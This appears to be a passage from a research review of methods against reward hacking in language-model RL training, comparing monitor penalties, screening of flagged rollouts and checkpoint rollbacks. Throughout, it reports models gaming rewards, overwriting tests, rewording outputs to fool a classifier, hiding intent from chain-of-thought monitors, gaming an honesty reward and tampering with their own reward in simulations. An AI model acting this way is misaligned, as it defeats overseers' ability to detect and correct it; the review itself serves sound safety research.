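
Wong and colleagues define *monitor reward dominance* as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward at the start of training. With a solve rate of 20%, the average reward for format and correctness is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1. The standard probe wrongly flags 9.6% of honest rollouts, so a penalty of 3.0 lowers the reward by 0.29 on average, and the dominance is about 0.26. The Qwen3 235B judge wrongly flags 3.5%, so its dominance is about 0.10, within the range of 0 to 0.15 that Wong and colleagues report for judges.

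These estimates use only the false-positive rate because the untrained model hacks in fewer than one rollout in a thousand. Dominance therefore mostly measures how heavily the monitor penalizes rollouts that don't hack. A developer can raise dominance by increasing the penalty or by accepting more false positives.

High dominance went with less hacking (correlation −0.65, as reported earlier) and, for probes, with more drift (correlation −0.24). The average drift under the standard probe is coincidentally also −0.24. Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift (the squares of the correlations). Stronger penalties thus suppress hacking fairly dependably and increase drift only slightly on average. Drift in a given run is hard to predict, so a developer who uses strong penalties has to measure it.

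### When the penalty depends on wording

One detector failed almost completely once training used it as a penalty. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems in an environment designed to elicit cheating. The model had up to three turns and could edit its solution and the test file. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed were cheats.

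The detector was a simple classifier that scored solutions from 0 to 1 based on which words appeared in the finished files. The penalty was ten times that score, and passing the tests earned a reward of 1. Jiang and colleagues measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher score than a randomly chosen honest solution. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240, when the classifier usually gave honest solutions higher scores than cheats. Of 344 cheats, 339 scored below 0.5, and cheating was back to 46% of the passing training rollouts.

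HackTrace, a second detector not used in this run's training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. It reads the activations the model computes while writing. The model had changed its wording but was still cheating.

Another penalty, based on 22 features of the code's structure and literal values, remained effective over the same 240 steps. Cheating stayed at 1.2% and the AUC at 0.98. With only the seven features for literal values, cheating had already reached 10.5% by step 120. The difference is probably that the model can avoid a flag by changing its wording and still cheat, but it can't tamper with a test without changing the test's code.

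Activation-based penalties also remained effective. With HackTrace as the penalty, at twice or ten times the reward for passing, cheats made up 1 to 5% of passing solutions. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the kind of probe Taufeeque and colleagues used, which reads the activations after asking the model whether it responded truthfully. The probe's results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. In one set of runs, the cheating rate was 82% with no penalty. With the probe, it was 53% at a weight of 0.5, 39% at 1 and 4% at 10. With HackTrace, it was 81%, 30% and 3% at the same weights.

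The penalty can fail at low weights even if the model doesn't evade the detector. At a weight of 1 or below, a caught cheat can still earn more than an honest failure, as the break-even rule predicts. When Jiang and colleagues extended the weight-1 runs to step 360, cheating fell to zero under HackTrace but was 51% under the truthfulness probe. Whether a given weight stops cheating can therefore depend on the detector.

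Activation-based penalties did better in these results than in those of Wong and colleagues, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on 133,009 labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of task. The labels counted failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats ranked attempts poorly, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65.

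The runs were also much smaller. With eight rollouts per step, 360 steps give the model 2,880 attempts, under 3% of the number in one of Wong and colleagues' runs, so a rare way of evading HackTrace might never have come up. The failure of the word-based classifier is all the more worrying because it took fewer than 2,000 attempts.

### Keeping one detector out of training

When the model is penalized for hacks a monitor flags, the disappearance of flags can mean either that the model has stopped hacking or that the monitor no longer detects the hacks. A detector that doesn't affect the reward can help tell these apart. In Jiang and colleagues' run, the word-based classifier flagged very few cheats while HackTrace flagged nearly all of them, so comparing the two would have revealed that the classifier was missing cheats.

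However, the reserved detector must have different blind spots. In the first three runs that Wong and colleagues trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When they scored the same runs with three judges not used in training, accuracy also fell, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only three runs, and the confidence interval for GLM 5.1 extends from 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues add that stronger judges or better prompts might have resisted better. Still, these results give little reason to trust another language model with similar instructions as an independent check.

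HackTrace was a different kind of detector from the classifier it exposed, since one uses activations and the other uses text. If the penalty comes from an LLM judge, an outcome check is a natural choice for the reserved detector, because the wording of an answer can't change the result of a hidden test. A reserved detector can also be slow or expensive, since it only needs to check a sample of rollouts. If 5% of the rollouts the monitor lets through are exploits, a sample of 200 will contain about ten.

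A developer who reserves a detector gives up a training signal that might have reduced hacking further. Reserving it also doesn't remove selection entirely, because a developer who repeats a run until the reserved detector flags nothing is selecting for runs that the detector misjudges. This pressure is far weaker than a penalty's, since choosing the best of 16 runs uses at most four bits of information, while a penalty applies a verdict to every rollout.

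### Penalties on the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and this reasoning often reveals an intention to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for two widespread exploits while training one of its most advanced models. GPT-4o caught 95% of these exploits when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could read only the model's actions and outputs.

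They then tested what happens when such a monitor affects the reward. A less advanced model had to repair small programs and could edit the tests, though the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed some once the model's edits to the tests were undone. A GPT-4o monitor read only the model's reasoning. In the ordinary run, where the monitor did not affect the reward, cheating rose steadily. The monitor's recall approached 100% because the model openly stated its plans.

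In the other run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag the solution, which amounts to cancelling the reward for a caught exploit. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the ordinary one, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. Early in training, the penalty had clearly helped, and the model solved more problems honestly without cheating more. Baker and colleagues could tell when this changed only because they had a separate measure of cheating, and they warn that developers may not have one for more complex tasks.

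The experiment made evasion unusually easy because the monitor could not see what the model did. The exploit was also simple enough to carry out without written planning. Harder exploits may require explicit reasoning, which would give the monitor more evidence to detect.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter answers from finished models, sampling up to 32 until one passed. They point out that if such a filter misses anything, the bad answers that remain are exactly those that fool it. Accepted cheats stayed rare throughout training for the ordinary model, but for the penalized model they quickly became more common from about a quarter of the way through. Filtering a finished model does not change what it writes next, whereas discarding during training reinforces whatever passes, so the ordinary model's low rate is weak evidence of how screening would work in reinforcement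 learning.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders not have access to a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. A monitor that doesn't influence the reward could still read the chain of thought under these recommendations.

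Graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI concluded that this had not damaged the ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI also states, in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce this ability meaningfully. Neither finding contradicts Baker and colleagues, who withheld the reward whenever the reasoning revealed cheating. A grader that reads the reasoning while scoring something else probably puts much less pressure on that reasoning.

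Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that penalties based only on outputs can also obscure the reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in story writing, where the grader scored only the finished story. The share of reasoning traces that named the website the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Naming the website isn't deceptive, but the increase shows that training on answers can greatly change reasoning that nobody scores. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during training it measures how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which would help reveal such indirect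 effects.

### Adding penalties as new exploits appear

A developer can also respond to evasion by updating the check during the run. Baldo and colleagues did this with Dynalize on counselling and story writing, two tasks for which no program can verify the answer. The main reward came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Such models tend to overvalue certain habits, and the model being trained learns to repeat them.

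Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. The program removes a penalty when sampled answers no longer trigger it.

With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while quality on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. With the added penalties, quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Final scores on the story benchmark were 54.8 without the penalties and 60.5 with them. The language model that judged the counselling benchmark had also proposed the penalties, which could have favoured the method. But the difference was larger when Kimi K3 was the judge, with scores of 3.54 without the penalties and 4.06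 with them.

The method reduced the exploits without eliminating them. Of the 20 habits it found in counselling, the rarer ones disappeared within a few steps of the penalty, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. The judge that applied the penalties also measured these rates, so some of the decline could reflect habits the judge no longer detected, but the benchmark results make it unlikely that this explains the whole decline.

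The method also adds new penalties late. The proposer samples two answers for each of 16 prompts and must find a habit in the answers to at least two of those prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 1% of answers, it meets this condition in only 4% of inspections. The chance rises to 47% for a habit in 5% of answers and 84% for one in 10%. The program therefore usually doesn't penalize a habit until it appears in several percent of answers. One opening phrase spread just as fast with the method as without it until a penalty for that phrase took effect.

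Baldo and colleagues then tried correcting the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the habits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model on the combined set. When they trained the counselling model against the new reward model without penalties, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model turned up mostly different habits, as the selection argument predicts for any repair that covers only known exploits. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about using flagged exploits to fix training environments, since unflagged exploits keep working. They expected the selection pressure toward unflagged exploits to be very slight and had not yet seen evidence of it.

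## Penalizing and discarding measured side by side

Two benchmarks compared penalizing detected hacks with discarding them, or screening, using the same model and the same loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, from December 2025, penalties prevented hacking more often, while screening reduced coding ability slightly less. In the much larger 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, though the two benchmarks differ more in their advice than in their results.

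### Three seeds per setting

*Steering RL Training* used the test-overwriting environment, 200 training steps and a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for correctness. It compared five monitors: ground truth, ground truth with 10% of the verdicts flipped, ground truth with 30% flipped, a probe, and an LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each monitor was tested with three seeds, making 15 penalty runs and 15 screening runs in total. After training, each model answered 113 test problems ten times, with the loophole open to measure hacking and closed to measure coding ability. The untrained model solves about 12% of these problems.

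With the ground-truth monitor, the hacking rate ended at about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models also solved significantly more problems than models trained without the loophole. This is surprising, because training without a loophole should be the best case. The post suggests two explanations that it does not test. Models may attempt something like test-overwriting even when no loophole exists, or hacking may be correlated with poor reasoning.

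The probe gave the best result of any imperfect monitor. Under penalties, none of its three runs contained more than three exploits among 51,200 rollouts. The probe was only 80% accurate during these runs, but since they contained almost no exploits, nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms. Under screening, one of the three probe runs ended in hacking. With the judge, penalties kept all three runs below 20% hacking, whereas two of the three screening runs failed. Both responses reduced coding ability much more with the judge than with the probe.

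Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Three of the four screening failures came from the probe and the judge, so the fourth presumably came from a monitor with flipped verdicts. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or jumped to between 40% and 60%, so an average over three seeds mainly reflects how many of them jumped. For example, the 90% monitor's average of 15% under penalties comes from a single run with high hacking.

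These counts alone are weak evidence. If the choice of response made no difference, spreading five failures at random over the 30 runs would put at least this many in the screening runs about 16% of the time. The result is more believable because it agrees with the theory, in which a penalty pushes down the share of flagged rollouts and screening does not.

At equal monitor accuracy, screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher than penalizing on coding ability, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.3. For a model that starts at 12%, 4.3 points would be a large gain and 0.3 a negligible one. The estimate comes from fitting performance against monitor accuracy for both methods and comparing them at the average accuracy of 75%.

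That adjustment is weak because it uses the monitor's accuracy during training, which depends partly on how the run went. Accuracy fell by about 16 points in runs that ended in hacking, so the comparison may match a screening run whose monitor deteriorated with a penalty run whose monitor was poor from the start. A developer wants to know what happens when the monitor stays the same and only the response changes. The monitors with flipped verdicts provide the closest test of this because their accuracy is fixed, and with them too, penalties reduced coding ability more than screening did.

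Monitor accuracy mattered at least as much as the choice between penalizing and discarding. It correlated with final coding performance at 0.83 across the screening runs and 0.75 across the penalty runs.

### Ten seeds per setting

Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per setting and doubled the coding runs to 400 steps. They counted a run as failed if hacking broke out or the run degenerated. With the standard penalties, most runs ended in hacking, whether the flags came from the probe or from the Qwen3 235B judge. Models penalized using the judge's flags finished slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those penalized using the probe's flags finished slightly worse. Both finished well below models trained without the loophole.

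In the study's ranking, screening gives the model the least information about the monitor, an all-or-nothing penalty gives more, and a graded penalty gives the most. When Wong and colleagues pooled the probe and judge runs, failures were less common where the model received more of this information. So penalties still prevented more hacking than screening did, as they had in 2025.

The table summarizes the coding results. Entries for 2025 come from *Steering RL Training* and those for 2026 from Wong and colleagues.

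| Monitor | Hacking under a penalty | Hacking under screening | Coding performance | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 2025: about 0% of answers | 2025: 0.9% of answers; 2026: breakout in 4 of 10 runs | 2025: above the no-loophole baseline under both | No errors to exploit, but attempts and correct solutions with overwrites go unflagged |
| Ground truth with flipped verdicts (2025) | Above 20% in 1 of 6 runs | Above 20% in probably 1 of 6 runs | Penalty costs more than screening | Random errors leave no pattern to learn |
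| Probe trained on exploits (2025) | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs | Better than with the judge | Accuracy fell sharply in the failed screening run |
| Probe trained on general deception (2026) | Most runs | Hacking still occurred | Penalty: slightly below the untrained model | Drift of −0.24 under penalties, none under screening |
| Haiku 4.5 judge (2025) | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs | Large losses under both | Answers grew very long in one failed screening run |
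| Qwen3 235B judge (2026) | Most runs | No benefit over a penalty | Penalty: slightly above the untrained model | Judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three penalty runs |

### Medical chat

Wong and colleagues' second environment tests flattery instead of cheating on code. The model answers patients' questions from an online medical forum, and Qwen3 235B grades each answer by comparing it with a physician's. In a blind check of 50 comparisons, human reviewers agreed with the grader on 96%. To create the loophole, the researchers added a leading question to every prompt. Half of these questions suggest a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one, such as "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums and protect against cavities?"

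An answer that matches the physician's scores 1.0. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient scores 0.5, and any other wrong answer scores 0. The model learned to agree with patients and also picked up habits that the grader did not directly reward. It told patients they were absolutely right and presented the correct diagnosis as an unlikely alternative to the patient's.

A model that always agrees with the patient earns 1.0 when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, or 0.75 on average. Wong and colleagues call this a poor strategy because correct answers earn more, but that holds only for questions the model can answer. On the standard training questions, the untrained model is right only about 25% of the time, so agreeing remains a good strategy until the model becomes much better at medicine.

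The standard probe penalty did not reduce this behaviour. The improved version lowered the probe's threshold, used easier questions, and replaced the penalty with screening. Together, these changes cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2.

The 22.4 points came from all three changes together, and a rough calculation shows how much the other two could have contributed. Suppose a question comes with a wrong suggestion, and the penalty is 1.0, equal to the correctness reward. At the standard threshold, the probe catches 18% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. Agreeing with the suggestion then earns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 on average, while answering independently earns about 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. Agreeing still earns more reward despite the penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's failure.

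On the easier questions, the model initially answers correctly about 56% of the time, and at the lower threshold the probe catches 75% of exploits and wrongly flags 48% of other answers. With a penalty, agreeing would earn −0.25 and answering independently 0.08, so a penalty could have reversed the incentive here too.

Wong and colleagues also undid the changes one at a time and found that each, including screening, had contributed. However, undoing screening meant applying a penalty at a threshold chosen for screening. When the probe wrongly flags almost half of the honest answers, a penalty heavily penalizes those answers, whereas screening only discards them. The result therefore favours screening at one loose threshold, but does not show whether the best screening setup beats the best penalty setup, which might use a stricter threshold or a different penalty size.

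The judge runs are another reason for caution. Their improved version kept the penalty but changed the threshold, the questions and the judge. Hacking fell by 23.2 points with no loss of performance, so an intervention without screening did at least as well.

Screening may still have had an advantage here, because a sycophancy probe probably flags many answers that agree with a correct suggestion. These count as false alarms, but dropping them would stop training from rewarding the general habit of agreeing, much as dropping every test overwrite in the coding environment would stop it from rewarding overwriting.

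### Biography writing

In the biography environment, one language model extracts the factual claims from each biography, a second checks them against the opening of the person's Wikipedia article, and a third rates the writing. The reward adds three scores between 0 and 1: correctness (the share of claims that the article supports), detail (the number of claims, up to 15) and quality. It then subtracts a small amount if the text is too simple. The loophole is a changed weighting that counts detail twice.

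A model trained without the loophole scored 0.37 for detail, 0.49 for correctness and 0.54 for quality. With detail counted twice, its reward would be about 1.77. An unmonitored model trained with the loophole scored 0.96, 0.11 and 0.39, for a reward of 2.42.

Screening with the probe, at a lower threshold and with easier subjects, cut hacking by only 9 points and left the scores at 0.88 for detail and 0.11 for correctness. Hacking was slightly lower when Wong and colleagues removed either the screening or the easier subjects alone.

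The probe's weakness explains this better than the choice between penalizing and discarding does. Lowering the threshold raised its recall on the calibration data only from 62% to 68%. The probe caught about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training, and its false-positive rate on the calibration data was 32%. If that rate also held during training, the probe flagged invented biographies no more often than honest ones, so its flags carried almost no information and neither response could have worked well.

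Wong and colleagues define performance in this environment as the reward with all weights equal. The unmonitored model scores 1.46 on this measure, and the model trained without the loophole scores about 1.40. The model trained with the best judge penalty scores only 1.25, although the penalty reduced hacking by 86 points. Because this score can fall while honesty improves substantially, the separate scores for correctness and detail are more informative.

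### Why the advice changed

In 2025, penalties looked like the stronger choice for preventing hacking. For probes, Wong and colleagues now recommend screening because it prevents representation drift, which the earlier comparison in *Steering RL Training* did not measure. They do not base this recommendation on less hacking in the coding runs, where screening still let exploits through.

Drift matters most to a developer who wants to keep using the probe after training, or to use other tools that read the model's activations. A developer who cares only about how often the model hacks has much less reason to switch. The argument does not apply to judges.

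The two studies also used different probes. The 2025 probe was trained on exploits, including test overwrites, written by models that had already learned to hack. It separated exploits from honest answers with an AUC of 0.99. The standard 2026 probe was trained without coding examples, and its AUC on code was 0.84. It is a more realistic test of what a developer could do before knowing the exploit, and it failed much more often.

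Penalties again suppressed hacking when Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on coding exploits. The best penalty result of 2025 therefore held up over more seeds and longer runs, although on somewhat easier problems. But Wong and colleagues also measured drift in the runs with a new data order, and the 2025 runs may have drifted too without anyone noticing. The 2025 runs also used a simple probe, logistic regression, and Wong and colleagues found in early experiments that such probes became easy to evade as answers grew longer.

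The judge results are harder to reconcile, because penalties from a judge worked in all three runs in 2025 but failed in most runs in 2026. Luck could explain the difference, but if more than half of such runs fail, the chance of three successes in a row is less than one in eight. The shorter training in the 2025 runs probably helped, since a monitor may only delay reward hacking.

The judges' instructions differed too. The 2025 prompt gave overwriting the evaluation function as an example of hacking, while the 2026 prompt described hacking only in general terms. Haiku also caught more exploits than Qwen3 235B but raised many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues now recommend this tradeoff, although it led the models in the Haiku runs to lose a good deal of coding ability.

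But the results for ground-truth screening are compatible, because the three earlier runs were too few and too short to rule out later breakouts.

The claims grew more cautious over time. A workshop version from early 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covers only the coding and medical environments. It reports that the best interventions matched models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. (Its abstract lists "penalizing" and "negatively rewarding" flagged rollouts as separate methods and does not mention screening, so one of the two is probably a mistake for "screening".) In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wong and colleagues wrote that better monitors cut hacking across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. The later version of the paper says that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, but that no method fully prevented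 it without affecting performance. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's own medical result for the improved judge.

### One small model with known loopholes

All of these runs trained Qwen3-4B. Larger models may find subtler exploits, and Wong and colleagues expect that probes for those exploits may be harder to train. The model also answered without a chain of thought, which removed a source of evidence for the monitor but left the model no room to plan how to evade it. It is therefore unclear whether penalizing or discarding would work better with a reasoning model.

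The researchers had planted each loophole and could label every exploit, which made the measurements possible. Wong and colleagues also used labelled answers from the same environments to set the thresholds for their judges and for the medical and biography probes. A developer facing an unknown exploit has no such labels. Real exploits are also likely to be more varied, which should cause monitors to miss more of them and so make both penalizing and discarding less effective.

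Even ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the breakout rate. Four breakouts in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and none in three runs with a rate as high as 63%. The cost of computing limits how far anyone can narrow these ranges. Computing for the 2025 study cost $7,909, according to Wong's funding request, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*. The 670 runs in the 2026 study took 8 to 12 GPU-hours each, or roughly 5,400 to 8,000 hours in total on Nvidia's H200 chips.

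### Comparisons by other groups

There is little independent confirmation. In a comment on the funding request, Michael Clark, who uses the 2025 code for his own research, wrote that it replicates. His comment supports the claim that the environment produces hacking, but it is not evidence about how penalties compare with screening.

Khalifa and colleagues compared penalties with filtering, but they filtered fine-tuning examples rather than rollouts. Both methods did better than inoculation prompting at preserving the model's ability to solve the study's number puzzles honestly. Inoculation prompting tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. Filtering needs exact labels only once, for a fixed set of examples, whereas a penalty needs them at every training step.

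Ward and colleagues, including Wong, also tested penalties on the same puzzles. They trained Qwen3-8B with a monitor that catches every answer in which the model replaces the test function with one that always passes, but misses every other exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of its answers, using several methods. Under the penalty, it stopped replacing the test function but learned to delete the part of the test that checks whether each number appears only once. It did this in about 26% of its answers, while the monitor would have detected no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

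The paper's own method, which lets flagged rollouts update only a removable set of neurons, avoided this outcome. After training, with those neurons removed, the model hacked in almost none of its answers and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. The remaining neurons learn nothing from flagged rollouts, as with screening, but the removable neurons stay active while the model writes its rollouts, and flagged exploits keep their full reward. During training, the model therefore kept using the exploit that the monitor could see, in up to 38% of its answers, and had little reason to switch to a hidden one.

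Ordinary screening doesn't give the model a removable part to absorb the exploit, so an undetected exploit updates the same weights as an honest solution. Ward and colleagues expect screening to fail when the monitor has a consistent blind spot, just as penalties do. Their main comparison had no screening runs, and their runs with Qwen3-8B also included a second coding environment without a loophole, which directly trained the neurons that remain after removal. No experiment has yet compared penalties and screening directly, with the same blind spot and enough seeds to tell them apart.

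## Rolling training back to a checkpoint before the exploit

Penalties and screening affect only the updates that training has yet to make, whereas a rollback also undoes earlier ones.

### The procedure and its cost

The developer first has to notice that exploits are increasing. The monitor may flag a growing share of rollouts, or the model may suddenly pass tasks it had failed for many steps. Reading those rollouts shows how the exploit works, and searching the saved rollouts for the same trick shows when it began. Plain text patterns may be enough for this search, as they were for both of the widespread exploits in the OpenAI run that Baker and colleagues monitored.

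Suppose the program saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, the exploit rate starts to rise at step 90, and the developer notices at step 110. The newest checkpoint, from step 100, already includes ten steps of updates that rewarded the exploit, so the developer has to go back to step 50. That discards 60 steps, or 15,360 rollouts at 256 per step. Forty of those steps came before the rise and mostly taught the model to solve problems. With checkpoints every ten steps, the developer could return to step 80 and lose only 30 steps.

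In general, a rollback loses the training steps between the start of the exploit and its detection, plus those between the last clean checkpoint and the start of the exploit, which average half the checkpoint interval. In the runs of Wong and colleagues, 60 steps took less than two GPU-hours. Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage, since a checkpoint that can resume training needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights, and Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains.

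Restoring the weights but not the optimizer's running averages would undo part of the rollback. One of these averages tracks recent gradients and, in Wong and colleagues' runs, keeps 90% of its value at each step. If the program kept the average from step 110, that average would push the restored model towards the exploit by about as much as nine more steps of the old run (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on add up to 9). The program also has to return the learning rate to its value at step 50 and delete any answers from the discarded steps that it saved for reuse.

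### What to change before resuming

A rollback alone probably won't prevent further hacking. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, even though each started from a model that hardly ever exploited the grader. The checkpoint from step 50 is no less prone to hacking than that model. If the program also restores the data order and random-number state, the run will largely repeat itself.

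Every failed attempt wastes another 60 steps in the example. If half of the resumed runs fail again, the developer loses 120 steps on average before one succeeds. If nearly all of them fail, training never gets much past step 110.

The developer therefore has to close the loophole or, if that is impossible, add a penalty or screening from step 50 onwards. Exploits are rare again at that point, so screening out every suspicious rollout removes far fewer rollouts than it would at step 110.

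*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint, doubling the weight of the KL term, and adding the exploit to the reward model's examples of bad answers. Doubling the KL weight would do little in the test-overwriting environment. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, training with a KL weight of β can multiply the odds of an exploit, relative to an honest failure, by up to

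$$e^{3.0/\beta}$$

where 3.0 is the difference between their rewards. On a problem that the model cannot solve, keeping an exploit that starts at 0.09% of answers below 1% would take a β of about 1.2. Wong and colleagues use 0.001.

Changing the order of the training problems may help more. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that predicts onset, the step at which exploits first make up half of all rollouts. It tracks how often the model solves, exploits or fails each problem, and uses a few real runs to estimate how rewarding one kind of answer on one problem changes the answers to others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight training setups of Qwen3-4B with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between repeats of the same setup.

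Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four problem orders, which they tested in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. This only delays hacking, but that is enough if the run ends first. They also found that starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones made hacking happen sooner, possibly because honest rewards become scarce once only hard problems remain. Wong and colleagues recommend either easier problems or a curriculum, but these results suggest that developers should be careful with a curriculum. Neither study tried changing the order after a rollback.

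### What a rollback removes that a repair leaves behind

By step 110, training has rewarded every exploit that the monitor missed. Repairing the grader does not reverse those updates, and on problems the model never solves, the repaired reward does not discourage overwriting. A penalty discourages it only when the monitor catches it, and works slowly once overwriting has become dominant. Restoring the checkpoint from step 50 removes all later updates, including those that rewarded exploits nobody has found.

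Still, a mid-run repair can work quickly. During the OpenAI run, the model found two exploits that worked in nearly every training environment. One was to exit before all the tests had run, and the other was to skip tests by raising an exception. Baker and colleagues report that the team patched the bugs behind each exploit after noticing it, and that the exploit's rate then plummeted. The habit may have faded so fast because the model solved enough tasks honestly to have another way to earn reward. The measurements cover only these two exploits, so they don't show whether the model kept a broader tendency to look for others.

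That broader tendency is the best argument for a rollback. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

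Repairing only the environments that mentioned a reviewer might not have removed the notes from other environments, where the habit had already spread. Anthropic later showed how far such habits can spread by deliberately training a model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the resulting model attacked third-party systems and tampered with its own reward. But the account of the February rollback gives no hacking rates from before or after it, and Anthropic did no parallel run that repaired the environments and kept the three days of training. The account shows that a large developer thought the rollback was worth losing those three days, but it doesn't establish that rolling back worked better than a repair would have.

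A rollback also depends on detecting the hack early. Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training, when returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant discarding most of the run.

Other developers describe only repairs to the training environment. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent learned to fetch the reference solution from the project's Git history or download the source code from the internet. The developers disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked most network access. Anthropic made a much broader repair in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for exploits, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them.

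Restoring an earlier version of a deployed model and pausing training both leave the training run's existing updates in place, unlike a rollback to a checkpoint. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and gave users the previous one. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause.

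### Choosing a checkpoint when hacking starts slowly

No checkpoint after the start is completely clean, because even at its initial rate of 0.09%, Qwen3-4B writes about a dozen overwrites by step 50, and the ones that work earn full reward. The developer is looking for the latest checkpoint before the rate rises, and finding it takes many samples. In 1,000 answers, a model with a rate of 0.09% produces about one overwrite and a model with a rate of 1% about ten, which is enough to tell them apart. In 100 answers, both may well produce none.

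An exploit that appears in only about 1% of outputs can soon become common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Rarer words took longer to spread, but none of the starting rates tested was low enough to prevent it.

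Using these words took no skill, whereas a real exploit may need practice before it earns any reward. Deng and colleagues found that hacking can take longer to become dominant in a model with a higher initial hacking rate, because the outcome also depends on the training setup. Prime Intellect kept the model and settings fixed and changed only the word. Comparing checkpoints from a single run is closer to Prime Intellect's experiment, so the rate should be a useful but incomplete guide there.

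The variance of rewards within a group peaks too late to be a useful warning sign. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where half the stories contained the word. For a reward that is either given or not, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that receive it. This is always largest at p = 50%, so the peak only shows that the exploit has reached half of the answers.

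To find when the exploit began, the developer can test a few checkpoints across the run, note which two it appeared between, and then test the checkpoints in that interval. An auditing agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) succeeded this way in three cases. In a fourth, it compared only the first and last checkpoints, which can show that a model hacks but not when it started.

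Narrowing the interval works only if hacking rises steadily. In Wu and Tang's runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), early overwriting faded before returning around step 25, so a checkpoint from step 20 would look clean. But Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts during this lull taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which made their later overwrites more effective. A developer who finds a checkpoint that looks clean should therefore also check the ones before it.

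### Predicting exploits before they appear

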